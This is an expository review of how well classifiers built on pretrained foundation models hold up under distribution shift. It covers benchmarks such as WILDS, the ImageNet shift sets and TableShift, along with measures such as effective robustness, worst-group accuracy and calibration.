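# Whether models pretrained on large unlabelled data generalise across distributions when used as classifiers

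## What is being compared

A foundation model is a neural network pretrained on large, broad data so that other people can adapt it to many tasks. One of the most common is classification, in which the adapted model sorts images, texts or records into classes, such as tumour and healthy tissue, or toxic and harmless comments. People adapt the model using labelled examples from certain places and times, then use the classifier on data from others. This change in the data is called a distribution shift, and researchers disagree about how well pretraining protects a classifier against it.

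*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts taken from practice, includes lymph-node slides of breast cancer metastases from five Dutch hospitals, ten slides from each. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues cut the slides into patches and trained a network on about 300,000 patches from three of the hospitals to tell whether the centre of a patch contained tumour tissue. Averaged over ten training runs, its accuracy was 93.2% on other patches from those three hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a fifth hospital, which they chose because its patches looked the most distinctive. Guessing would give 50%. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reruns this baseline and gets similar results, with 96.6% accuracy at the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two hospitals left out of training.

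The three training hospitals are the reference distribution and supply the labelled data for building and validating the classifier. The fifth hospital is the shifted distribution. Laboratories stain tissue to make its cells visible, but their dyes, procedures and scanners differ, so the same kind of tissue comes out in different colours. Koh and colleagues consider staining the main source of the problem. They also checked whether the fifth hospital's patches were simply harder. When they moved one of its ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so unfamiliarity explains a good part of the loss. The 93.2% is a somewhat generous baseline, though, because those patches came from the same thirty slides as the training patches, and accuracy might already have been lower for a new patient at a familiar hospital.

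This network had no pretraining. One pretrained on millions of slides from many hospitals might have done better at the fifth hospital, but Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that the usual pretraining methods capture any differences in the data, including those between hospitals' stains.

### From a pretrained model to a classifier

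Pretraining produces an encoder, a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, called the representation of $x$. Self-supervised pretraining derives its training target from the data, without human labels, in one of several ways. Contrastive learning takes two altered copies of one image, for example cropped or recoloured, and trains the network to give them similar representations and to give different images dissimilar ones. Masked prediction hides part of the input, such as a patch of an image or a word in a sentence, and trains the network to fill it in from the rest. Self-distillation trains one copy of a network to match the output of a second, more slowly changing copy that receives a different crop of the same image. Image-text matching trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that an image's representation is close to that of its own caption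 and far from those of other captions. Next-word prediction, used to train GPT-type language models, trains the network to give a high probability to the word that follows.

Training on these objectives can help a classifier even though none of them refers to its classes, such as tumours or toxic comments. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025) show this with a toy example in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*. The data are points on two intersecting discs in three-dimensional space, each disc is a class, and only 15 points have labels. A conventional classifier trained on those 15 points classified about 70% of new points correctly. The researchers then used up to 1,000 unlabelled points to learn a two-dimensional representation, with a method that places each point close to an altered copy of itself. They trained a linear classifier on the same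 15 labelled points in that representation, and its accuracy rose as they added unlabelled points. Accuracy did not rise when they learned the representation with kernel principal component analysis, an older technique. The new points all lay on the same two discs, so the experiment shows that unlabelled data can help when labels are scarce, but it doesn't test generalisation to a different distribution.

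A pretrained model can be made into a classifier in three main ways. One is zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled examples of the task. With an image-text model, the user writes a description $t_c$ of each class $c$, the text encoder $g$ maps it to a representation $g(t_c)$, and the classifier picks the class whose representation is closest to $f(x)$. With a language model, the user can put the text and a question about it in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the possible answers. An encoder trained on images alone cannot process text, so it needs some addition to work this way.

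A linear probe needs labels but leaves the encoder unchanged. It learns one set of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class, and picks the class with the largest $w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$. Because so little is learned on top of the representation, researchers also use probes to find out what a representation contains. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, trained simple classifiers of this kind on the outputs of ten models pretrained on tissue images. Using the representations from one of these models, Phikon-v2, they could identify the correct cancer type out of five for 83% of patches and the correct medical centre out of five for 99.3%.

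Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's weights on the labelled data, together with a final layer that assigns the classes. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, note that full fine-tuning typically beats zero-shot classification and linear probing on the reference distribution. A developer may also fit a linear probe first, or start from the zero-shot classifier, and fine-tune from there. The method matters for any comparison under shift because two classifiers built from the same pretrained model can behave quite differently on new data.

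### What "unlabelled" and "narrower" cover

DINO-type vision models learn by self-distillation from images alone, while CLIP-type models learn from images with captions. Nobody labelled the captioned images for a classification task, but a caption such as "a tabby cat on a sofa" gives much of the information a label would, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe such models as having natural language supervision. Some other large vision models learned from a very large number of ordinary class labels. All three kinds are called "pretrained models" in the literature, so a result about pretraining in general may be weak evidence about pretraining on unlabelled data.

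Most of the evidence on everyday photographs, and much of what researchers know about fine-tuning and robustness, comes from CLIP-type models. Studies of tissue slides mostly test image-only models, along with a few image-text models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two models in their controlled tests, CLIP and AugReg, the second of which was trained on labelled images. For text classifiers, the pretrained model is a language model trained on text alone.

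Even image-only pretraining relies on human knowledge, because somebody has to choose the alterations that should leave an image's meaning intact. In the toy case of Esser and colleagues, one of the two alterations rotated each point within its own disc, which requires knowing the disc and therefore the class. They acknowledge this and call the alteration hypothetical. In practice the choice is subtler. For example, recolouring tissue patches during pretraining builds in the assumption that stain is unimportant.

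Unlabelled pretraining data can also come from the test distribution. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets. For the tumour task, these included 600,030 patches from the test hospital, separate from the test patches. The paper tested several ways of using the added data, including self-supervised pretraining. Compared with ordinary supervised training, it found clear gains only on the tumour patches and a set of satellite images. An improvement after pretraining on a hospital's unlabelled slides is useful, but it does not show that the classifier would work at a hospital absent from its training data.

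The term "narrower supervised model" also covers several kinds of model. One is a network trained from scratch on the labels of one task, like the tumour classifier above. Another is a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs of everyday things, and then fine-tuned. The WILDS baseline for recognising animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras is an example. Its score, an average over species that gives rare animals as much weight as common ones, fell from 47.0 with familiar cameras to 31.0 with new ones. A third kind is a supervised system that specialists built for one field, such as MegaDetector, an animal detector trained on a large body of wildlife-camera images. MegaDetector usually improves species recognition, but Koh and colleagues left it out of their baselines, partly because its training data are not public. For the tumour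 slides, they mention specialised training methods that artificially vary the stain and had closed the gap between hospitals on a variant of the same data.

Which of these models a study uses as its baseline strongly affects what it finds. Kömen and colleagues credit biomedical foundation models with drastic gains over standalone supervised models and over pretraining on non-biomedical data. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) makes the weaker claim that classifiers built on such models are starting "to match or surpass the narrower supervised systems that preceded them". Both claims can be true, since a network trained from scratch is a much weaker baseline than a mature system for the same field. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* compares frozen pathology foundation models with an ImageNet-pretrained network of matching architecture,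 which comes close to isolating what pretraining on tissue adds. The ImageNet model is the narrow control in that study, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues count ImageNet among the datasets for pretraining, so the same network could be on either side of the comparison. The distinction is even less clear for text, because the standard WILDS baseline, DistilBERT, is itself a small language model pretrained on unlabelled text.

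### Kinds of shift

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines three of the usual kinds of distribution shift by which part of the relation between inputs $x$ and labels $y$ changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the right label for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs built on daytime photographs might be used on darker ones taken at night. In label shift, the classes become more or less frequent, so $p(y)$ changes, but each class looks the same as before. This happens when a tumour classifier developed on samples that are half tumour is used in screening, where tumours are rare. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes. If a website decides that an insult it used to tolerate now counts as toxic, the same comment gets a new label, and no representation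 of the comment can reveal the new rule.

Koh and colleagues describe subpopulation shift by treating the data as a mixture of groups, $P = \sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution of group $d$ and $q_d$ its share. Every group in the test data also appears in the training data, and only the shares change. The usual practice is to report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, because accuracy on any mixture of the groups is at least that high. Their example is a classifier of toxic comments, where the groups are comments that mention particular demographic identities. The DistilBERT baseline, which was pretrained on unlabelled text, classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall but only 56.0% in its worst group, so pretraining evidently did not prevent the gap.

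Real shifts seldom fit one definition. The move to the fifth hospital is mainly a covariate shift, because the stain differs, but the patients may differ too, and pathologists in different places may draw the edge of a tumour slightly differently. Koh and colleagues balanced the classes in every split, which removes the label shift that a real hospital would introduce. If one hospital in the reference data supplies mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, the stain correlates with the label, and a classifier can use it as a shortcut. The stain is then a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly emphasise another distinction, between shifts that only change how often familiar inputs occur and shifts that introduce inputs the reference distribution could not have produced.

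### Two questions and four views

Claims that a pretrained model "generalises better" often conflate higher accuracy on the shifted data with a smaller drop in accuracy than expected from the model's accuracy on the reference data. There is an expected drop to compare against because, for many shifts, models trained from scratch follow a regular trend in which higher accuracy on the reference data goes with higher accuracy on the shifted data.

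Accuracy on shifted data and effective robustness can rank models differently. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds that of networks trained from scratch with the same reference accuracy. Suppose, using invented figures, that networks trained from scratch with 80% reference accuracy reach about 60% on the shifted data, and those with 90% reach about 74%. A pretrained model that scores 90% on the reference data and 74% on the shifted data is far more accurate after the shift than the weaker networks, but it has no effective robustness because it only matches networks with the same reference accuracy. A second pretrained model that scores 80% and 70% is less accurate on the shifted data than the first, but it has about ten points of effective robustness. A hospital choosing between the two should take the first, though a researcher who wants to know whether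 pretraining changes how a classifier responds to a shift will learn more from the second.

The evidence has led to four views, some of which are compatible. The first is that broad pretraining makes classifiers robust, because a model trained on very varied data depends less on the peculiarities of any one labelled dataset. The second is that the robustness comes from the contents of the pretraining data, so a model does well on sketches, or on a certain hospital's slides, because it was pretrained on similar images. The third, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues defend, is that pretraining helps a classifier extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs but does not correct biases in the labelled data. The fourth is that narrower supervised models are often enough, especially where specialists know what will change and can train for it. For the fifth hospital, the first view implies adopting a broadly pretrained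 model, the second finding out whose slides it was pretrained on, the third rebalancing the labelled cases across hospitals, and the fourth training an ordinary network on artificially varied stains.

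## Test sets and measures of generalisation

Most of the evidence for the four views comes from a few public test sets. Each pairs a reference distribution with a shifted one that has the same classes, so researchers can score one classifier on both. The sets differ in what changes between the distributions. They also differ in how their makers picked the shifted examples, which affects what the scores mean.

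### Test sets built around ImageNet

For everyday photographs, the reference distribution is usually ImageNet. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They distinguish natural shifts, which use unmodified images, from synthetic shifts, which are made by altering existing images.

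Of these test sets, ImageNet-V2 differs least from the original ImageNet. Its makers followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could, with only small differences in the crowdsourcing. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy still falls by about 12 points for most models trained on ImageNet and by about 6 points for the original CLIP models. People score about the same on both sets, so an ideal classifier should lose almost no accuracy.

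ObjectNet shows real objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints, so a classifier can't rely on a chair standing upright in a dining room. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. A later critic found problems with its labels, but a substantial drop in accuracy remained after he allowed for them. ImageNet-R contains paintings, patterns and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. Both remove much of the colour and texture of a photograph but keep the shape. Models pretrained on images from the web may already have been trained on many such pictures. LAION-C, a newer test set, is an attempt to avoid this problem.

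ImageNet-A consists of labelled images from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites that were misclassified by a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained on ImageNet. The shift is therefore defined by one model's errors, which produces odd results discussed below.

ImageNet-C consists of existing test images with added noise, blur, simulated fog or snow, or compression artefacts. These synthetic changes are easy to make and control, but results on them are weak evidence of how a model will handle natural shifts, such as a change of camera. Across the non-standard models Taori and colleagues tested, the correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24. For adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to fool a classifier, the correlation was −0.05. No single corruption consistently predicted performance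 on natural shifts either.

### Test sets taken from practice

In WILDS, every example belongs to a domain, such as a hospital, a camera or a reviewer. Its tumour slides and wildlife photographs test a classifier on domains absent from the training data, and the usual score is an average over the test data. Its toxic comments test subpopulation shift, and the score is the classifier's performance on the group where it does worst.

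Some datasets combine new domains with subpopulation shift. In FMoW, the classifier identifies land use from satellite images. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted test images from 2016 to 2018, and the final score is accuracy in the region where the classifier does worst. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that was right for 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. In the Amazon dataset, the classifier predicts the sentiment of a product review. Each of the 2,586 reviewers counts as a domain, because people differ in how they write and how generously they rate.

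Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if models trained in the standard way performed markedly worse after the shift. They examined several others, including Yelp reviews by different users and object recognition for self-driving cars in different places, and left them out because performance barely dropped. Because WILDS contains only shifts known to reduce performance, researchers can use it to test whether a method helps with such shifts, but not to estimate how often an ordinary classifier would fail in a new setting.

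TableShift serves a similar purpose for tabular data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) uses three of its datasets to test nine models pretrained on large collections of tables, many of them artificial. Such a model takes labelled rows as part of its input and classifies new rows without any change to its weights. In Voting, the task is to predict whether a respondent to American election surveys voted, and the shifted distribution is the Southern states. In Childhood Lead, the task is to predict whether a child has raised blood lead levels, and the shift is in household poverty. In HELOC, the task is to predict whether a borrower will repay a home equity credit line, and the shift is in how many borrowers repay.

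Loza and colleagues scored the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The drop in ROC-AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the shift, with the largest drops on Childhood Lead. Small differences on HELOC deserve little weight because its reference test set has only 278 rows, so chance alone can easily move ROC-AUC by about 0.03.

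| Test set | What the classifier predicts | What changes from the reference data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Object in a photograph | Small differences in a repeated collection procedure |
| ObjectNet | Object in a photograph | Background, rotation and viewpoint |
| ImageNet-A | Object in a photograph | Only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | Object in a picture | Art, patterns and other renditions |
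| ImageNet-Sketch | Object in a picture | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-C | Object in a photograph | Added noise, blur, weather or compression |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Tumour in a tissue patch | Hospital |
| iWildCam (WILDS) | Animal species | Camera site |
| FMoW (WILDS) | Land use | Year, with the worst region as the score |
| CivilComments (WILDS) | Toxicity of a comment | Weight given to each demographic group |
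| Amazon (WILDS) | Sentiment of a review | Reviewer |
| Voting (TableShift) | Whether a person voted | Region of the United States |
| Childhood Lead (TableShift) | Raised lead in a child's blood | Household poverty |
| HELOC (TableShift) | Repayment of a credit line | Share of borrowers who repay |

### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy on the line is the trend mentioned earlier, in which models with higher accuracy on the reference data also have higher accuracy on the shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

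On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line once the researchers had rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This function maps an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 98% to about 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. Taori and colleagues used the logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for an accuracy $p$, which has nearly the same shape. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in rescaled accuracy for 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on the satellite images.

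When models' accuracy on a shifted test set is plotted against their accuracy on the reference test set, the line through the points is usually below the diagonal. Models therefore lose accuracy under the shift, but by an amount that can be predicted from their reference accuracy. Training for longer, adding more data from the reference distribution or changing the size of the network moves a model along this line but not above it.

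Nobody has a full explanation, but Miller and colleagues give a simple case in which the line can be derived. Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and that inputs are points in $d$ dimensions, normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier picks the class by the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, and its accuracy is

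$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

The shift then replaces $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ with $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

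The first term on the right is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second term is close to zero when $d$ is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. All linear classifiers therefore fall close to the same line, however good or bad they are.

The argument assumes that whoever trained the classifier had no information about $\Delta$. Pretraining data may contain such information, in which case $\theta$ can lean towards $\Delta$ and the classifier can lie above the line. In this toy case, a pretrained model can beat the trend only if its pretraining data contained information about the shift, which is close to the second of the four views. That information could be quite general, though, such as the fact that lighting and viewpoint vary.

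### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, is a model's vertical distance from the line. On the probit scale,

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}} - \Phi\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}) + b\right),$$

where researchers fit the slope $a$ and the constant $b$ to a set of baseline models that have had no special treatment.

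In an invented example, a shift has $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, and a model has 80% accuracy on the reference data. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)$ is about 0.84, the rescaled prediction is 0.34, which gives a predicted accuracy of $\Phi(0.34)$, or about 63%. If the model reaches 70% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is about 7 points. On the same line, the predicted accuracy is 78% for a model with 90% reference accuracy and 87% for one with 95%. An ordinary model therefore loses 17 points if its reference accuracy is 80% but only 8 if it is 95%, so the raw drop is a poor basis for comparing models of different quality.

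A classifier can have high effective robustness and still not be useful. With the same $a$ and $b$, a model that scores 30% on both sets has an effective robustness of 15 points, because the line predicts only 15%, yet it is wrong most of the time. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, and scored each group of frames by the worst one. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one of these video sets. Compared with the same architecture trained normally, however, such networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a treatment produces in a given model. They count a treatment as useful only when both effective and relative robustness are positive.

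A simpler alternative is the fraction of reference accuracy that a model keeps after the shift. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports this fraction alongside effective robustness. It needs no baseline models, but it favours models with high reference accuracy. Two ordinary models on the invented line, with reference accuracies of 80% and 90%, keep 79% and 87% of that accuracy respectively, although neither handles the shift better than the trend predicts.

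### The choice of baseline and reference set

Effective robustness also depends on which models define the line. For the wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one trend and networks trained from scratch followed another. The second trend was looser, accounting for 54% of the variation, compared with 88% for the pretrained networks. A fine-tuned model can therefore lie on one line but far from the other. Networks trained from scratch are the natural baseline for testing whether pretraining helps, but older pretrained networks should define the line when testing whether a new foundation model is better than they are.

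The choice of reference test set can reverse which models look more robust. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. For a given accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models mostly had higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2 than the ImageNet models, and so seemed more robust. The researchers then built a reference test set from YFCC, labelling its images by matching captions to ImageNet class names. For a given accuracy on that set, the ImageNet models mostly did better on ImageNet-V2. Each group looked more robust when the reference set came from the other group's training data, because a model has low accuracy on unfamiliar reference data, which lowers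 the ImageNet-V2 accuracy predicted for it.

Shi and colleagues propose fitting a plane instead of a line, with accuracy on both reference sets as predictors. They tested this on CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction of CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small images. With CIFAR-10 as the only reference set, models trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points. Adding ImageNet as a second reference set reduced this to 0.6 and improved the fit. The apparent gains of CLIP-type models on the ImageNet shifts also shrank.

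Crabbé and colleagues accept this result but still measure robustness from ImageNet alone, because zero-shot CLIP models clearly hold up better under shifts from ImageNet. This measure is useful to someone whose labelled data resemble ImageNet. The plane is better for testing whether a training method adds anything beyond familiarity with the data. But if broad data make a model robust by making it good at many kinds of image, holding accuracy on those images fixed hides part of the benefit.

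### Shifts without a line, and saturated test sets

For some shifts, reference accuracy does not reliably predict shifted accuracy. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, models with about 95% reference accuracy scored between 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, and 95% at the unseen hospital. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relationship, while heavily altering the training images narrowed the spread but did not remove it. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide and hospital are very similar, so the test set contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests. When the researchers imitated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, shifted accuracy became more erratic, mainly when the near-copies were in the test set. For such shifts, a single reported score, from a foundation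 model or any other, may depend a lot on luck.

Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images can also break the trend. The line accounted for 44% of the variation when the noise was equally strong in all directions, and 93% when it had the same pattern of correlations as the images. The Gaussian model predicts this, because the derivation above assumes that the spread of the data changes by the same factor in every direction.

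The plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy bends at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to select ImageNet-A's images. Less accurate networks score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Taori and colleagues found that, above the bend, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. A test set filtered in this way is very hard for models like the one that filtered it, but can soon become easy for newer models. Taori and colleagues give the example of Swag, a filtered test of common sense. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT, a language model pretrained on unlabelled text, scored 86%.

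A test set is saturated when good models score close to the maximum, so it can no longer separate them and leaves little room for effective robustness. On the invented line above, a model with 99% reference accuracy should reach 96.6% after the shift, so even a perfect score would give it only 3.4 points of effective robustness. A test set can also stop being useful when the shift no longer lowers scores. Most of the models that Loza and colleagues ran on Voting in their 2026 results had a reference ROC-AUC of 0.88 to 0.90 and did almost as well in the South, so there is little to learn about robustness from that dataset. HELOC has more room for improvement, with reference scores between 0.70 and 0.74. Camelyon17 is also still a useful test of networks without pretraining, since its baseline did much worse after the shift when it was rerun in 2026.

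### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy, $\min_g \text{acc}_g$, is the lowest accuracy over a set of named groups $g$, and is the usual score for subpopulation shift. The groups may be demographic, as in CivilComments, or they may be regions, hospitals or topics.

*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports accuracy by topic for detectors of false news on Chinese social media. Two detectors had nearly the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their worst topics. A third averaged 88.65% but scored 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science, so its average is a poor guide to its accuracy on science news.

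Worst-group accuracy is often noisy because the worst group is often small, and taking the minimum over many noisy scores makes a classifier look somewhat worse than it is. With 100 examples and a true accuracy of 75%, chance shifts the measured accuracy by about 4 points in either direction, and sometimes by 8. More seriously, someone has to know which groups matter and record which group each example belongs to.

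### Averages that hide an opposite trend

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether the overall trend hides parts of the shifted data, not identified in advance, where models with higher reference accuracy do worse. Other researchers had taken accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful spurious features are rare. They reasoned that if models often gained reference accuracy by learning shortcuts that fail elsewhere, the better models would do worse after a shift, and overall they do not.

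The OODSelect study trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. Its method gives every example a weight between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights to make the correlation between reference accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible, while keeping the number of selected examples close to a chosen value. The study tested each selection on models that were not used to choose it.

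Researchers trained models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormal finding, then tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across models, the correlation between reference and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the full fifth collection, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77%). Models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity.

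On photographs from a wildlife camera site, the correlation was 0.89 across all 6,122 images but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000, which included bobcats partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The researchers also found subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower that covered about half of the CivilComments test data and 41% of the patches from Camelyon17's fifth hospital. In PACS, where the shifted images are sketches, the largest such subset covered only 6%.

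Controls are important here because a search for low correlations might find them in any data. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, which suggests that the method isn't just selecting hard or mislabelled examples. The chest X-ray result also held, though more weakly, when the models used for selection and testing came from different network families.

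However, the size of a subset, such as the 77%, is not the share of patients for whom a better model is worse. A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not how much accuracy changes. Images that every model classifies correctly barely affect it, so a large subset can include many of them and a smaller number on which the better models fail.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested zero-shot image-text models on the selected image subsets, and the correlations stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against taking this as proof of robustness. The models were not trained on the task's reference data, so either both sides of the comparison were unseen, or both had been seen in pretraining because it included public datasets. Pretraining alone doesn't prevent the reversal either. The researchers found the CivilComments subset using text classifiers ranging from BERT to GPT-2, model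 families normally pretrained on unlabelled text.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes more broadly that popular test sets that show the line don't contain the harmful shifts in spurious features, and so don't test what people use them to test. Others reply that a feature isn't spurious if it still predicts the label across the shifted data as a whole. That reply is little help to a patient with a pleural condition, but it is more convincing for someone choosing a single classifier for the whole population, because models with higher reference accuracy still tended to be more accurate on the full set of X-rays.

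### Calibration

A classifier usually gives a probability along with its answer, and calibration is the match between those probabilities and how often it is right. Among all the cases to which a well-calibrated classifier gives 80%, about 80% of its answers are correct. The usual way to measure this is to sort the predictions into bins by stated probability and compute

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|,$$

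where $n$ is the total number of predictions, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}_b$ their average stated probability. A classifier that says 90% for 1,000 tissue patches and is right about 700 of them has an error of 20 points on those patches.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. On data split evenly between two classes, a classifier that picks a class at random and always assigns it a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Under a distribution shift, the more common worry is overconfidence, when accuracy falls but the predicted probabilities don't fall with it.

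*ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for estimating accuracy without labels, includes a check of this kind. It measured calibration error across the probabilities given to every class. The error was much greater on ImageNet-R and on RxRx1, a WILDS set of cell images from new experimental batches, than on ImageNet.

Measuring calibration requires labels from the new distribution, and a hospital installing a classifier may have none. One method in *ODP-Bench* estimates the accuracy of several models from how often they agree on unlabelled data. In theory the method requires good calibration, but it ranked accuracies well even without it. The rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy was 0.979 on RxRx1 and 0.926 on ImageNet-R, although calibration was much worse on RxRx1. Agreement can therefore help a hospital compare expected accuracies before it has any labels, but it doesn't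 show whether a stated confidence of 90% can be trusted for an individual patient.

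## The view that broad pretraining makes classifiers robust

People who hold this view argue that broad pretraining makes a classifier less dependent on spurious features. If most photographs of a certain fish in a labelled dataset show an angler holding it, a classifier can use fingers to predict the species. Few such shortcuts work across hundreds of millions of varied images, so a classifier built on a model pretrained on such a collection should lose less accuracy when the data change. Much of the view's appeal is that nobody has to know in advance what the change will be.

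### Zero-shot CLIP

The best-known early evidence comes from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021), which introduced CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, using 500,000 search queries to cover as many visual concepts as possible. They trained CLIP to match images with their texts in batches of 32,768 pairs. The best model's zero-shot classifier correctly labelled about 76% of ImageNet's validation images without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

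Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP models with ImageNet-trained models on the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues had assembled: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 is a convenient baseline because it has the same ImageNet accuracy as zero-shot CLIP. On average, it made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet images of the same classes. Every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models, and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy shrank by up to 75%. For example, if an ordinary network fell from 80% to 40%, a classifier with a 75% smaller gap would fall from 80% to 70%.

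Radford and colleagues reason that a zero-shot classifier can't exploit patterns peculiar to ImageNet, because it wasn't trained on ImageNet, but can still exploit misleading patterns that the pretraining data share with the test data. They caution that CLIP differs from ResNet-101 in the size and variety of its training data, in its use of captions and in being applied zero-shot, any of which could explain the result. Fang and colleagues later attributed it mainly to the training data. Most of the gain disappeared when Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet's labels, so the 75% figure for zero-shot CLIP doesn't apply to every classifier built on CLIP.

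A zero-shot classifier can also use class names chosen to suit each test set, an advantage that has little to do with resisting changes in the images. One of the video sets has a class called "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet classifier has to pool its scores for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers, while CLIP can use the word "person". Choosing class names in this way raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few sets.

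### Models pretrained on images alone

CLIP learned from captions, so its results are only indirect evidence about unlabelled images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The model has 6.7 billion parameters and learns by self-distillation and by predicting the representations of hidden patches. Most of its pretraining images came from about 17 billion public Instagram images. An automatic procedure grouped these by visual similarity and sampled evenly from the groups, which left 1.7 billion.

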